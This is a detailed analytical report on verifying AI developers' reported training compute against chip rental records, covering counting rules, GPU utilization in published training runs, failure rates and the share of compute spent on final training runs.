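Here, s is the number of tokens in each training sequence and h is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. With 2,048 tokens and 12,288 values, the method adds about 3%. A training run that requires 10^25 operations would execute 1.03 × 10^25. It would execute about 1.33 × 10^25 if the software repeated the whole forward pass (the calculation that turns an input into a prediction), and 1.5 × 10^25 in the example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Under the Commission's rule, the developer should report 10^25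 in all three cases.

A dishonest developer could claim that operations used to train a larger model were recomputation. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would limit this by capping the number of executed operations per required operation. Suppose the cap is 1.4 and an auditor has measured 1.5 × 10^25 executed operations, all from one training run. The run must then have required at least 1.07 × 10^25 operations, so a report of 10^25 would be too low. Without a cap, the auditor would need to know how the developer's software handles memory.

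### One project, three totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, after abandoning a version of the same size at 4 trillion tokens. It also uses an older model of the same size to generate 15 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and fine-tunes the new model on the best tenth. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token because it needs only a forward pass, while training takes about six. The training software also repeats every forward pass once, which adds a third to the training operations.

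The table shows what each rule would count, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The last column counts every operation in the project.

| Part of the project | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Everything executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Synthetic data | no rule | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Abandoned version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
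| Recomputation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 8.1 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 17.0 |

The highest total is more than twice the lowest, although nobody has hidden anything. The Forum's brief has no rule on synthetic data, so a developer following it could also arrive at 11.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the project is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer published its synthetic text, the total would fall to 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, even though the model itself would be unchanged. The disadvantage is that competitors could then train on the same text.

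Suppose all this work ran on 5,200 rented H100s over 90 days, which gives a ceiling of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for 16-bit numbers. The correct figure to report would be 20% of the ceiling under the Forum's rule, 28% under the Commission's and 43% if every operation counted. An auditor might know from similar projects that chips usually execute at least 35% of their peak capacity over a whole rental. That would be a reasonable minimum for executed operations, but an auditor who applied it to the developer's report would wrongly reject the correct figure under the Commission's rule.

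The counting rule affects two of the three factors used to calculate the model's training compute from the ceiling. Leaving out the abandoned version or the synthetic data lowers the project share, and leaving out recomputation means using model FLOP utilization instead of hardware utilization. An auditor who takes a floor for either factor from another company's project therefore has to check that the company used the same counting rule.

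### What an auditor has to settle before comparing

The auditor needs to know which rule the developer used, and which version. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's final guidelines with the consultation draft, shows that the draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at about 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The auditor must also find out whether the reported figure is the cumulative total or only the compute that updated the model's parameters.

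To compare a developer's reported total with the rental record, an auditor needs the total broken down by activity and a list of the work it leaves out. The auditor can then add up everything that ran on the rented chips and compare that sum with the record. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep details of the hardware used in each training phase, the utilization they measured and the assumptions behind their estimates. They also warn that when several jobs share the same chips, hardware measurements cannot separate out techniques that a rule excludes. A developer might have to run the excluded work on separate machines, which could slow it down.

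Under the Commission's rule, the reported figure can also include compute used elsewhere, such as to train another company's model that the developer started from. The auditor has to subtract this compute before comparing the figure with the rental records. Otherwise, it will offset any operations missing from the report.

Adding up a developer's reports can also count the same pre-training more than once. Suppose a developer pre-trains one model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes two versions of it, each with another 10^24 of fine-tuning. The correct figure for each version is 9 × 10^24, so the reports total 1.8 × 10^25, but the chips performed only 10^25 required operations. An auditor who checks the combined reports against a rental record must count the shared pre-training once. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period,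 such as six months. Under that rule, no report would include the fine-tuning of the other versions, though the developer would still be billed for it.

Finally, the auditor has to allow for the permitted error. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, while Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of it. Under the Commission's 30% margin, rental records show that a report is outside the permitted range only if the minimum derived from them is more than 1.3 times the reported figure. If the records and the auditor's floors prove that a model took at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a report of 9.5 × 10^24 is too low but within the margin, even though the model is above the EU's threshold and the reported figure is below it.

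## Utilization and lost time in published training runs and working clusters

An auditor who has settled the counting rule still needs minimum values for utilization and the active share, and past training runs are the obvious place to look for them. If no large run had fallen below 30% utilization, the auditor would have good reason to doubt a developer that claimed 10%.

Some developers publish the utilization they measured. Others publish only the accelerator-hours and the size of the model, from which readers can calculate the share of the chips' peak capacity that the training used. This share is usually lower than the utilization measured during the same run, because the hours normally include time lost to faults. It roughly equals utilization multiplied by the active share.

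### Two runs that both come to 35%

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the best-documented large training runs. According to Meta's figures in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page in the company's model catalog, it took 30.84 million H100-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Against the 16-bit peak, this comes to:

Ceiling = 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

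Implied share = 3.8 × 10^25 / 1.10 × 10^26 ≈ 35%

Meta also measured utilization during training at 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a late stage with very long texts. Lost time explains part of the difference between these figures and 35%. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. At 90%, a utilization of 41% during training averages 37% over the elapsed time.

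The rest probably comes from how Meta counted operations. Its budget matches the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out the comparisons between tokens. In its benchmarking instructions for the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the rule of thumb. With that correction, the implied share rises to about 38%, which fits Meta's measurements.

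DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It has slower connections between chips but the same peak 16-bit speed.

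Training compute = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Ceiling = 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Implied share ≈ 35%

The match with Llama is a coincidence. DeepSeek trained partly with 8-bit numbers, and its implied utilization is only 17% when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak. If an auditor set a floor of 20%, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues call typical, DeepSeek's honest report would pass when measured against the 16-bit peak but fail against the 8-bit peak.

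The two companies' hours also seem to measure different things. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800-hours. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.664 million hours, exactly the published total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the hardware, gives a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million hours. The published total therefore includes no time for faults or restarts.

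DeepSeek describes the training as remarkably stable, so it may have lost almost no time, but it seems more likely that DeepSeek calculated the hours from the speed. If it had lost 10% of its time, a cloud bill would have shown 2.96 million hours, implying a share of 31%. An auditor who used the 35% from DeepSeek's report as a minimum would then have rejected DeepSeek's own figure.

Measured utilization depends on which operations are counted. DeepSeek gives two values for the same training run, 43.7% and 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. The higher value includes comparisons between all pairs of tokens in a text, while the lower one includes only comparisons with earlier tokens, which are the ones the model needs. The same run could therefore pass or fail a 40% minimum, depending on which value is used.

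### Lower figures from Meta and xAI

The smaller models in Meta's release have much lower implied shares of peak throughput. The 70B model took 7.0 million H100-hours and the 8B model 1.46 million. If each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as the 405B model, the shares are 25% and 14%. Comparisons between tokens make up more of the work in small models, but counting them for texts of 8,192 tokens raises the shares to only about 29% and 18%.

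Meta trained all three models on the same type of chip. The hours for the smaller models may include more than one training run, or Meta may have put less work into making those runs efficient. An auditor who applied the 405B model's 35% utilization to the 8B model's hours would get 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the rule-of-thumb estimate.

Several other published figures are higher. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.5% for Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B, which trained on 2,048 A100s. *ALLaM* (2024), a report on models for Arabic and English, gives 135 to 167 trillion FLOP/s per A100, or 43% to 54% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, depending on the number of chips, the batch size and how the developers divided the work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with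 its MegaScale training system. *Thomson*'s estimate of 65% for its larger model is higher than all of these.

The lowest utilization figure for a frontier developer is xAI's, at around 11% across roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to an internal memo reported in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. A researcher at a rival company told the outlet that 11% was appallingly low, even though most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

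The report doesn't make clear whether the 11% covers only chips that were training. Training often comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study results and decide what to do next. If the figure is an average over all the chips, xAI could have been training at 35% utilization on fewer than a third of them at any moment. Someone working from a rental record would see the same low output per rented hour in either case.

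Problems with one of the company's data centres may have contributed. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX, which now develops xAI's Grok models, had trouble using the Colossus 1 site in Memphis for them. Communication with two other campuses more than 10 miles away was delayed, the network was aging, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic may get much more out of the same chips, particularly if it doesn't need to connect them to the other campuses. An auditor therefore can't assume that successive customers will achieve the same utilization on the same hardware.

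The table collects these figures as shares of the 16-bit peak. The number format behind xAI's figure is unknown.

| Model or operator | Chips | Measured utilization | Share implied by total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 49% | – |
| ALLaM | 128 to 1,024 A100s | 43–54% | – |
| ByteDance MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | 35% |
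| Llama 3.1 70B | H100s | – | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100s | – | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39–44% | 35% |
| xAI | about 500,000 GPUs | about 11% | – |

### What slows the chips down

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers spread the layers and the training data over thousands of chips. The chips must exchange results at every step, and some wait while this happens. In pipeline parallelism, for example, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group is idle until the first results arrive, and the first group runs out of work before the last one finishes. This idle time, called a bubble, took up 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step in DeepSeek's training, or about 10%.

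*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a formula for the size of the bubble compared with the time spent working:

Bubble ratio = (P − 1) / (V × M)

P is the number of groups in the pipeline, M is the number of pieces into which the developer splits each batch, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers each group holds. With 16 groups, 16 pieces and one block per group, the ratio is 15/16, so the chips would be idle for almost half the time. If each group holds eight smaller blocks instead, the ratio falls to 15/128, or about 12%. The chips, the model and the hourly bill are the same in both cases, and only the software differs.

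The number of pieces also helps explain why Llama's utilization fell from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the number of GPUs. To keep the total batch the same size, Meta gave each pipeline half as much data. A developer that rents more chips to finish sooner may therefore use each one less efficiently.

Memory also limits utilization. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory, and when memory is short they spend time on recomputation, which doesn't count towards utilization. Meta avoided recomputation in the main stage of Llama's training.

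Mixture-of-experts models require more communication. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens use, and the experts are spread across different computers. Connections between computers are about four times slower than those within one, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four computers. Even so, up to 20 of the processing units on each GPU handled communication during training instead of doing the model's calculations.

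Long texts can also reduce utilization. Llama's was lowest, at 38%, when it trained on texts of 131,072 tokens. This hardly affected the average, because the long-text stage covered only about 800 billion of the model's roughly 15 trillion tokens. A model that trained mostly on long documents might have a lower average.

Reinforcement learning can be much less efficient than any of these. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model grades them, and the developer uses the grades to update the model. To write one token of one answer, a chip has to read all the parameters from memory but performs only about two FLOP with each. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit parameters, so it would perform about 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, which is 0.3% of its peak. Writing 100 answers at once lets the chip use each parameter 100 times per read, which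 could raise utilization to at most 34%.

Answers also vary in length, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the longest one. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its reinforcement learning time writing answers at 5% utilization and 40% updating the model at 40% utilization. Its average utilization is 19%, even though the updates are as efficient as Llama's pre-training. Older runs are a poor guide to this kind of work because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3's training used only 5,000 of its 2.788 million H800-hours for the stages after pre-training and the extension to longer texts.

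*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a full range for utilization of below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. The range covers both training and running models, so it is wider than the range for pre-training alone.

Heat in the data center and slow individual chips have smaller effects. Meta saw Llama's training speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat. A single GPU that still works but runs slowly can hold up thousands of others. Mixing chip generations, as at Colossus 1, can have a similar effect. If half the chips are twice as fast as the rest and all receive equal work, the fast ones wait half the time and the cluster reaches at most two-thirds of its combined peak.

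### From rented hours to productive hours

The utilization figures for individual runs mostly describe chips that are already training. To estimate the active share, an auditor has to know how much of the rented time was productive, and there are several ways to lose time before that point:

- **Rented** time is what the customer pays for.
- **Allocated** time is the part in which the customer's scheduling software has assigned the chips to a job.
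- **Busy** time is the part in which the chips are executing that job.
- **Productive** time is the part whose results the job keeps.

If a fault stops a job 50 minutes after it last saved its progress, the job has to repeat those 50 minutes of work. The chips were busy during that time, but the time wasn't productive.

A large cluster can have many chips that the main job doesn't use. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of 24,576 GPUs but used at most 16,384 of them for the model. Meta owned the cluster and presumably gave the other chips different work. If a cloud customer rented a cluster that size and left a third of it unallocated, the implied share for the same training would fall from 35% to 23%.

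Time in a queue can also create a gap between rented and allocated hours. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes language models trained on a brand-new cluster, where faulty GPUs, maintenance and performance tests were more likely than usual. After every error, someone had to queue a new job by hand. The developers report an "effective" pre-training time of 49 days for their 7B model and say the real time was slightly longer. On a shared cluster, other users can run jobs while one job waits, but a cloud customer with reserved chips pays for them even during the wait.

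Large training jobs stop often. Meta reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3. Of these, 47 were planned, such as for firmware updates. Meta attributes about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU problems were the largest category, which Meta puts at 58.7% of the unplanned interruptions, although the counts in its own table come to 64%.

On average, something interrupted the job every 2.8 hours. If the job was productive for more than 90% of those 54 days, it lost less than 130 hours, or less than 17 minutes per interruption, including the restart and any repeated work. Meta achieved this with software that handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, and its staff had to intervene significantly only three times. If each interruption had instead taken an hour, which is plausible when someone has to restart the job by hand, the job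 would have been productive about 64% of the time.

Faults are also more frequent on some clusters than on others. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects figures from several projects, including Acme, a set of records from a cluster used to develop language models. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software for handling interruptions, cites another figure from Meta. Larger jobs have more parts that can fail, so the last column of the table gives GPU-hours per event.

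| Job | GPUs | Reported events | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | 992 | over 40 interruptions in two weeks | under 8,300 |
| Meta, 1,024-GPU job | 1,024 | one failure every 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Acme | over 1,000 | one failure every one to two days | 24,000–48,000 or more |
| BLOOM | 384 | one to two GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 51,000 |

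The comparison is rough because the projects didn't count the same things. For example, BLOOM's figure covers only GPU failures, while OPT's includes problems with the surrounding infrastructure. But the rates at Meta alone differ by a factor of six. A job with 16,384 GPUs that failed once every 8,100 GPU-hours would stop about every 30 minutes. Even if each interruption took only 17 minutes, the job would lose roughly half its time.

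Losses of that size do occur. The survey mentions a training run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilization but took about 57, so its active share was about 44%. At 40% utilization, the implied share would be less than 18%, even though the chips ran at a normal speed whenever they were training.

At the other extreme, ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept a job on 9,600 GPUs productive for 97% of the time over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. The paper also reports 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one over the same period. If they had all hit that one job, it would have failed every three minutes, which is hard to reconcile with 97%, so the counts probably include many other jobs at ByteDance. Failures without a clear error cause further loss because the system detects them through sudden jumps in the training measurements, after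 the fault has already damaged some of the work.

### Why the lowest published value is not a floor

Developers rarely write technical reports about runs they abandoned. The utilization figures they do publish often appear in papers that present a faster training method, such as MegaScale, so those figures are likely to be favorable. Meta describes its 38% to 43% as the result of careful tuning. The xAI figure became public only because somebody told journalists about an internal memo. Without that leak, the lowest figure for a frontier developer in the first table would have been Meta's 14%, and an auditor might have taken that as a safe minimum.

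Even a fair sample would not give a safe minimum. Suppose an auditor uses the lowest figure from nine runs as a floor for judging a tenth from the same population. Each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the lowest value, so one honest developer in ten would fall below the floor. Reducing that risk to 1% would take 99 comparable runs, and the comparison of hardware-based estimates by Erben and colleagues covered 23. The true risk is higher than these calculated risks because the available runs are selected for success.

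The best argument for assuming a minimum utilization is that low utilization is expensive. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes, the hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million. At 11% utilization instead of 35%, the same training would cost nearly $200 million. Developers have a strong reason to avoid this, especially in larger runs. The 8B model's hours would cost less than $3 million, so the savings may not justify weeks of engineering work. Low utilization should therefore be less common in the largest runs, which are also the ones regulators care about most.

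But xAI had one of the largest collections of GPUs and as much reason as anyone to use them well. A company in a hurry may accept low efficiency if fixing it would delay the next model. Some causes, such as an old network or a mix of chips, also take longer to fix than a training run lasts. The cost argument makes a very low figure surprising and gives an auditor a good reason to ask for the developer's training logs, but it does not show that the developer is lying.

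An auditor could narrow the comparison to runs with the same chip, a similar model and the same stage of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using such comparisons, together with theoretical models of how fast a given job can run, to estimate the highest utilization a developer could achieve. The inspector then assumes that all declared work ran at that utilization and treats any remaining chip-hours as unexplained. This protects against a developer that is more efficient than it admits.

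The assumption would cause trouble for many honest developers. According to the same report, developers commonly achieve around 50% utilization in training. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B account for 21.3 million H100-hours. The other 9.5 million would count as unexplained, and at 50% utilization they would be enough to train a hidden model with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. The report acknowledges the risk of such false alarms and suggests using a realistic estimate of the best achievable efficiency instead of a large overestimate, and offering developers technical help to reach it. Both ideas are reasonable for an international agreement with inspectors on site, but a regulator checking last year's cloud bill can't improve the efficiency of training that has already finished.

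Published runs are more useful for estimating how high utilization can go. Most are well tuned, so the highest values are probably close to what developers could achieve with the hardware and software of the time. A regulator might concentrate on customers that could have crossed a threshold at 70% utilization, for example, rather than at 100%. It would have to revise the figure as software improves, and it could no longer be certain that the remaining customers had stayed below the threshold.

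An auditor who adopted the lowest values anyway could still prove little. For the earlier example of 16,384 H100s rented for 90 days, the ceiling was 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. A utilization floor of 11% reduces this to 1.4 × 10^25. The auditor can't tell whether xAI's 11% already includes idle time, so to be safe they would also have to apply the 44% active share of the run that took 57 days. That gives a minimum of 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and even this assumes that all the productive time went into one model. A developer that used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP on those chips could report less than a seventh of that without contradicting the rental record.

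## How much of a developer's compute goes into the final model

The last example assumed that all the productive time on the rented chips went into one model, which gave a minimum of 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Large developers rarely work that way, but few publish how they divide their compute. The evidence on the project share comes from financial figures for a handful of companies and from open research projects that published accounts of everything they ran.

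### OpenAI's bill for 2024

OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, so nearly all its compute spending was rent. Epoch AI estimates the total at about $7 billion, of which $5 billion went to research and development (R&D) and nearly $2 billion to inference (running finished models for users). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending and 7% of the total.

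The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning the cost is spread across several years' accounts. Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, research compute would come to $4 billion and final training runs' share of R&D compute would fall to about 7%. Epoch adds training and research together because OpenAI hasn't said how it separates them.

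Epoch had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. It looked at models released up to the first quarter of 2025, since developers train a model some months before releasing it. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch assumed took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. The other models add less to the total. GPT-4o would have cost about $80 million at the top of Epoch's range for its training compute, assuming 35% utilization and $2 per hour.

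The estimate of $500 million could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even $1.2 billion for GPT-4.5 would be less than a quarter of the R&D spending. OpenAI's later accounts also fit Epoch's totals. TechSpot reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on all R&D, which would normally include salaries, and that its cost of revenue, which would include inference, was $2.65 billion.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

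MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for R&D. Denain and Wu compared both companies with OpenAI:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
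| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Only the spending totals come from the companies' disclosures. For the final runs, Denain and Wu took estimates of each model's training compute, mostly from Epoch's database, and converted them into dollars:

Cost = training compute / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training and fine-tuning, and the same price range as for GPT-4.5. For reinforcement learning, their article gives utilization as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another.

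MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. That figure is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes the research behind them.

The MiniMax total also conflicts with a separate Epoch AI breakdown based on the company's prospectus, which lists $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025 alone. That is more than Denain and Wu give for those nine months and the preceding quarter together, so one of the amounts or periods must be wrong. If the true twelve-month total is higher than theirs, MiniMax's share is below 22.6%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its total covers fees to outside computing services but leaves out hardware it owns.

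Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so an auditor could not use them to predict a developer's share from its position in the market.

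### Serving users takes a growing part

These percentages leave out inference, which also appears on the cloud bill. In 2024, R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, they would have been about 5% of the total.

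Other companies divide their spending differently. Epoch's figures imply that R&D accounted for 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 95% of Z.ai's in the first six months. The Anthropic figures are the least certain. They are based on press reports of the company's own projections of $4.1 billion in training costs, $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin. Epoch treats the remaining 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference compute, although it may include other expenses.

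Anthropic's stock market filing provides a rough check on Epoch's total of $6.8 billion for 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* reports that the company spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Epoch's total would require $4.5 billion in the second half of 2025, which is plausible given how fast spending grew.

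A developer's compute bill can rise while the compute used to train its newest model falls. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened at OpenAI. GPT-5 probably took less training compute because OpenAI had found that more post-training (the stages after pre-training) on a smaller model gave better results, but working out how to do this took many experiments. Epoch expected OpenAI's spending on R&D compute to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The rise was probably larger, since TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft alone. An auditor comparing the two years might suspect OpenAI of underreporting GPT-5's training compute, even though a larger bill and a smaller training figure were both to be expected.

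### From dollars to operations

The final training run's share of spending is close to its share of rented chip-hours if every chip-hour costs about the same. But prices vary, since older chips are cheaper and long reservations usually cost less per hour than on-demand rental. If a developer trains its final model on expensive new chips and runs its experiments on old ones, the final run's share of chip-hours is smaller than its share of spending.

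The share of operations can differ even more. Denain and Wu point out that research usually makes poorer use of the chips than a final run does, because jobs fail, researchers debug them and chips wait between experiments. Suppose final runs take 10% of the spending and average 40% of peak, while everything else averages 20%. If all chips cost the same, the final runs perform 18% of the operations:

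(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 18%

To compare a report with the ceiling, an auditor needs to know the model's operations as a share of the chips' peak capacity. Multiplying the spending share by utilization gives a rough estimate. Denain and Wu assume a median utilization of about 23% for pre-training, so accurate figures for all the models MiniMax released in the period would add up to about 5% (22.6% × 23%) of the ceiling on its R&D rental. The result for Z.ai is about 3%.

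These results are less sensitive to the assumed utilization than the spending shares are. If the true utilization was half as high, the final runs took twice as many hours and accounted for twice the share of spending, so the product of utilization and spending share stays the same. The results still depend on the estimates of training compute and the price per hour.

### Open projects that published their totals

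Some research projects have measured their own chip use or energy, so nobody has to estimate it from prices. The BigScience research workshop trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French supercomputer. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), estimates that the final training run caused about 37% of the project's emissions, and that intermediate training runs, evaluation and other processes caused the rest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives the same share for energy. Part of the remainder went into smaller BLOOM models, which the project also released. *BLOOM* also cites an estimate from the developers of Meta's OPT-175B that experiments and comparison models roughly doubled that model's total carbon footprint.

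AllenAI, the institute behind Tülu, has published two detailed accounts of its OLMo models. The first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), reports 459 megawatt-hours for 813 development runs and 913 megawatt-hours for the final runs. The final runs took two-thirds of the energy, a much higher share than at any of the three companies. But they produced 13 models, six of which AllenAI never released. The largest model, OLMo 2 13B, used 230 megawatt-hours, or 17% of the total for development and final runs. The 17% figure is more useful to an auditor because a developer reports training compute for one model at a time.

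The second account covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in a version that follows instructions and a version that reasons at length before answering. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million GPU-hours on H100s, of which the final runs took 1.49 million, or 18%. The paper compares this with the earlier project, where it says development took about 50% of total compute. Development in that project actually used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total, so the change between the two projects was larger than the paper suggests.

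| Project | What the project measured | All final runs | Largest single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Emissions | – | about 50% |
| BLOOM | Energy | – | 37% |
| OLMo models up to 13B | Energy | 67% | 17% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 18% | 15% |

The largest Olmo 3 model in this sense is the 32B reasoning version, counting the base training it shares with the 32B instruction version.

The 8.34 million H100-hours in the Olmo 3 data give a ceiling of about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP at the 16-bit peak. AllenAI trained the 32B model on about 6.3 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the ceiling. An accurate report would therefore be 96% below the ceiling. A provider that added up all these hours would find that the customer could have trained a model at three times the EU's threshold, although its largest model was at about an eighth of the threshold.

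Morrison and colleagues note that their result fits Denain and Wu's range for the three companies. If development uses chips less efficiently than final runs do, it performs fewer operations per GPU-hour, so the final runs' share is larger in FLOP than in GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues claim the opposite, that lower utilization in research would make the gap between final runs and development even larger in FLOP.

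### What fills the rest of the time

The Olmo 3 account shows how much development each stage of training required:

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 31.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 2.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 7.1% |
| Preference optimization | 0.07 million | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 0.50 million | 7.1% |
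| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 0.91 million | 8.7% |

Mid-training is a shorter stage after pre-training that uses more carefully selected data. It uses as much compute per token as pre-training, but the final runs were short, and AllenAI tried many combinations of data before choosing one. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its final runs were tiny, but AllenAI again tested many variants. Morrison and colleagues expect development's share of compute to keep growing because each new stage adds its own settings to explore.

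Development in their account includes failed runs, searches for good settings and comparisons between data mixtures. A commercial developer also evaluates models, trains some that it never releases, and serves customers, which can take half its compute or more.

Compute used to generate synthetic data may count only in part towards the reported figure. AllenAI used another 4.9 million GPU-hours for this, on AMD chips in the US government's Frontier supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues leave these hours out of the 8.34 million because the chips aren't directly comparable. Of all these activities, data generation is the most likely to count towards the reported figure, since the Commission's rule covers private synthetic data. If it does count, the operations could appear in AllenAI's report but not in the rental record for its main cluster.

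### Why an average is not a floor

At a large developer, then, any one reported training run normally uses less than half of the rented compute. An auditor should expect an honest company with a research programme and customers to report a run equal to 4% or 5% of the ceiling, and the percentage falls as the company grows. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the 16-bit peak, that many chips would have a ceiling of about 5.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would account for 0.2% of that ceiling.

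The project share for a reported model can be far below the lowest of these company shares, because the company figures cover about a year and add up all the final runs in that period. A developer may finish no large model in a given quarter, or report one small model from a year in which it trained several large ones. The true project share could then be close to zero, so a developer's claim of 2% isn't in itself suspicious, even if no known company uses less than 9% of its R&D compute on final runs.

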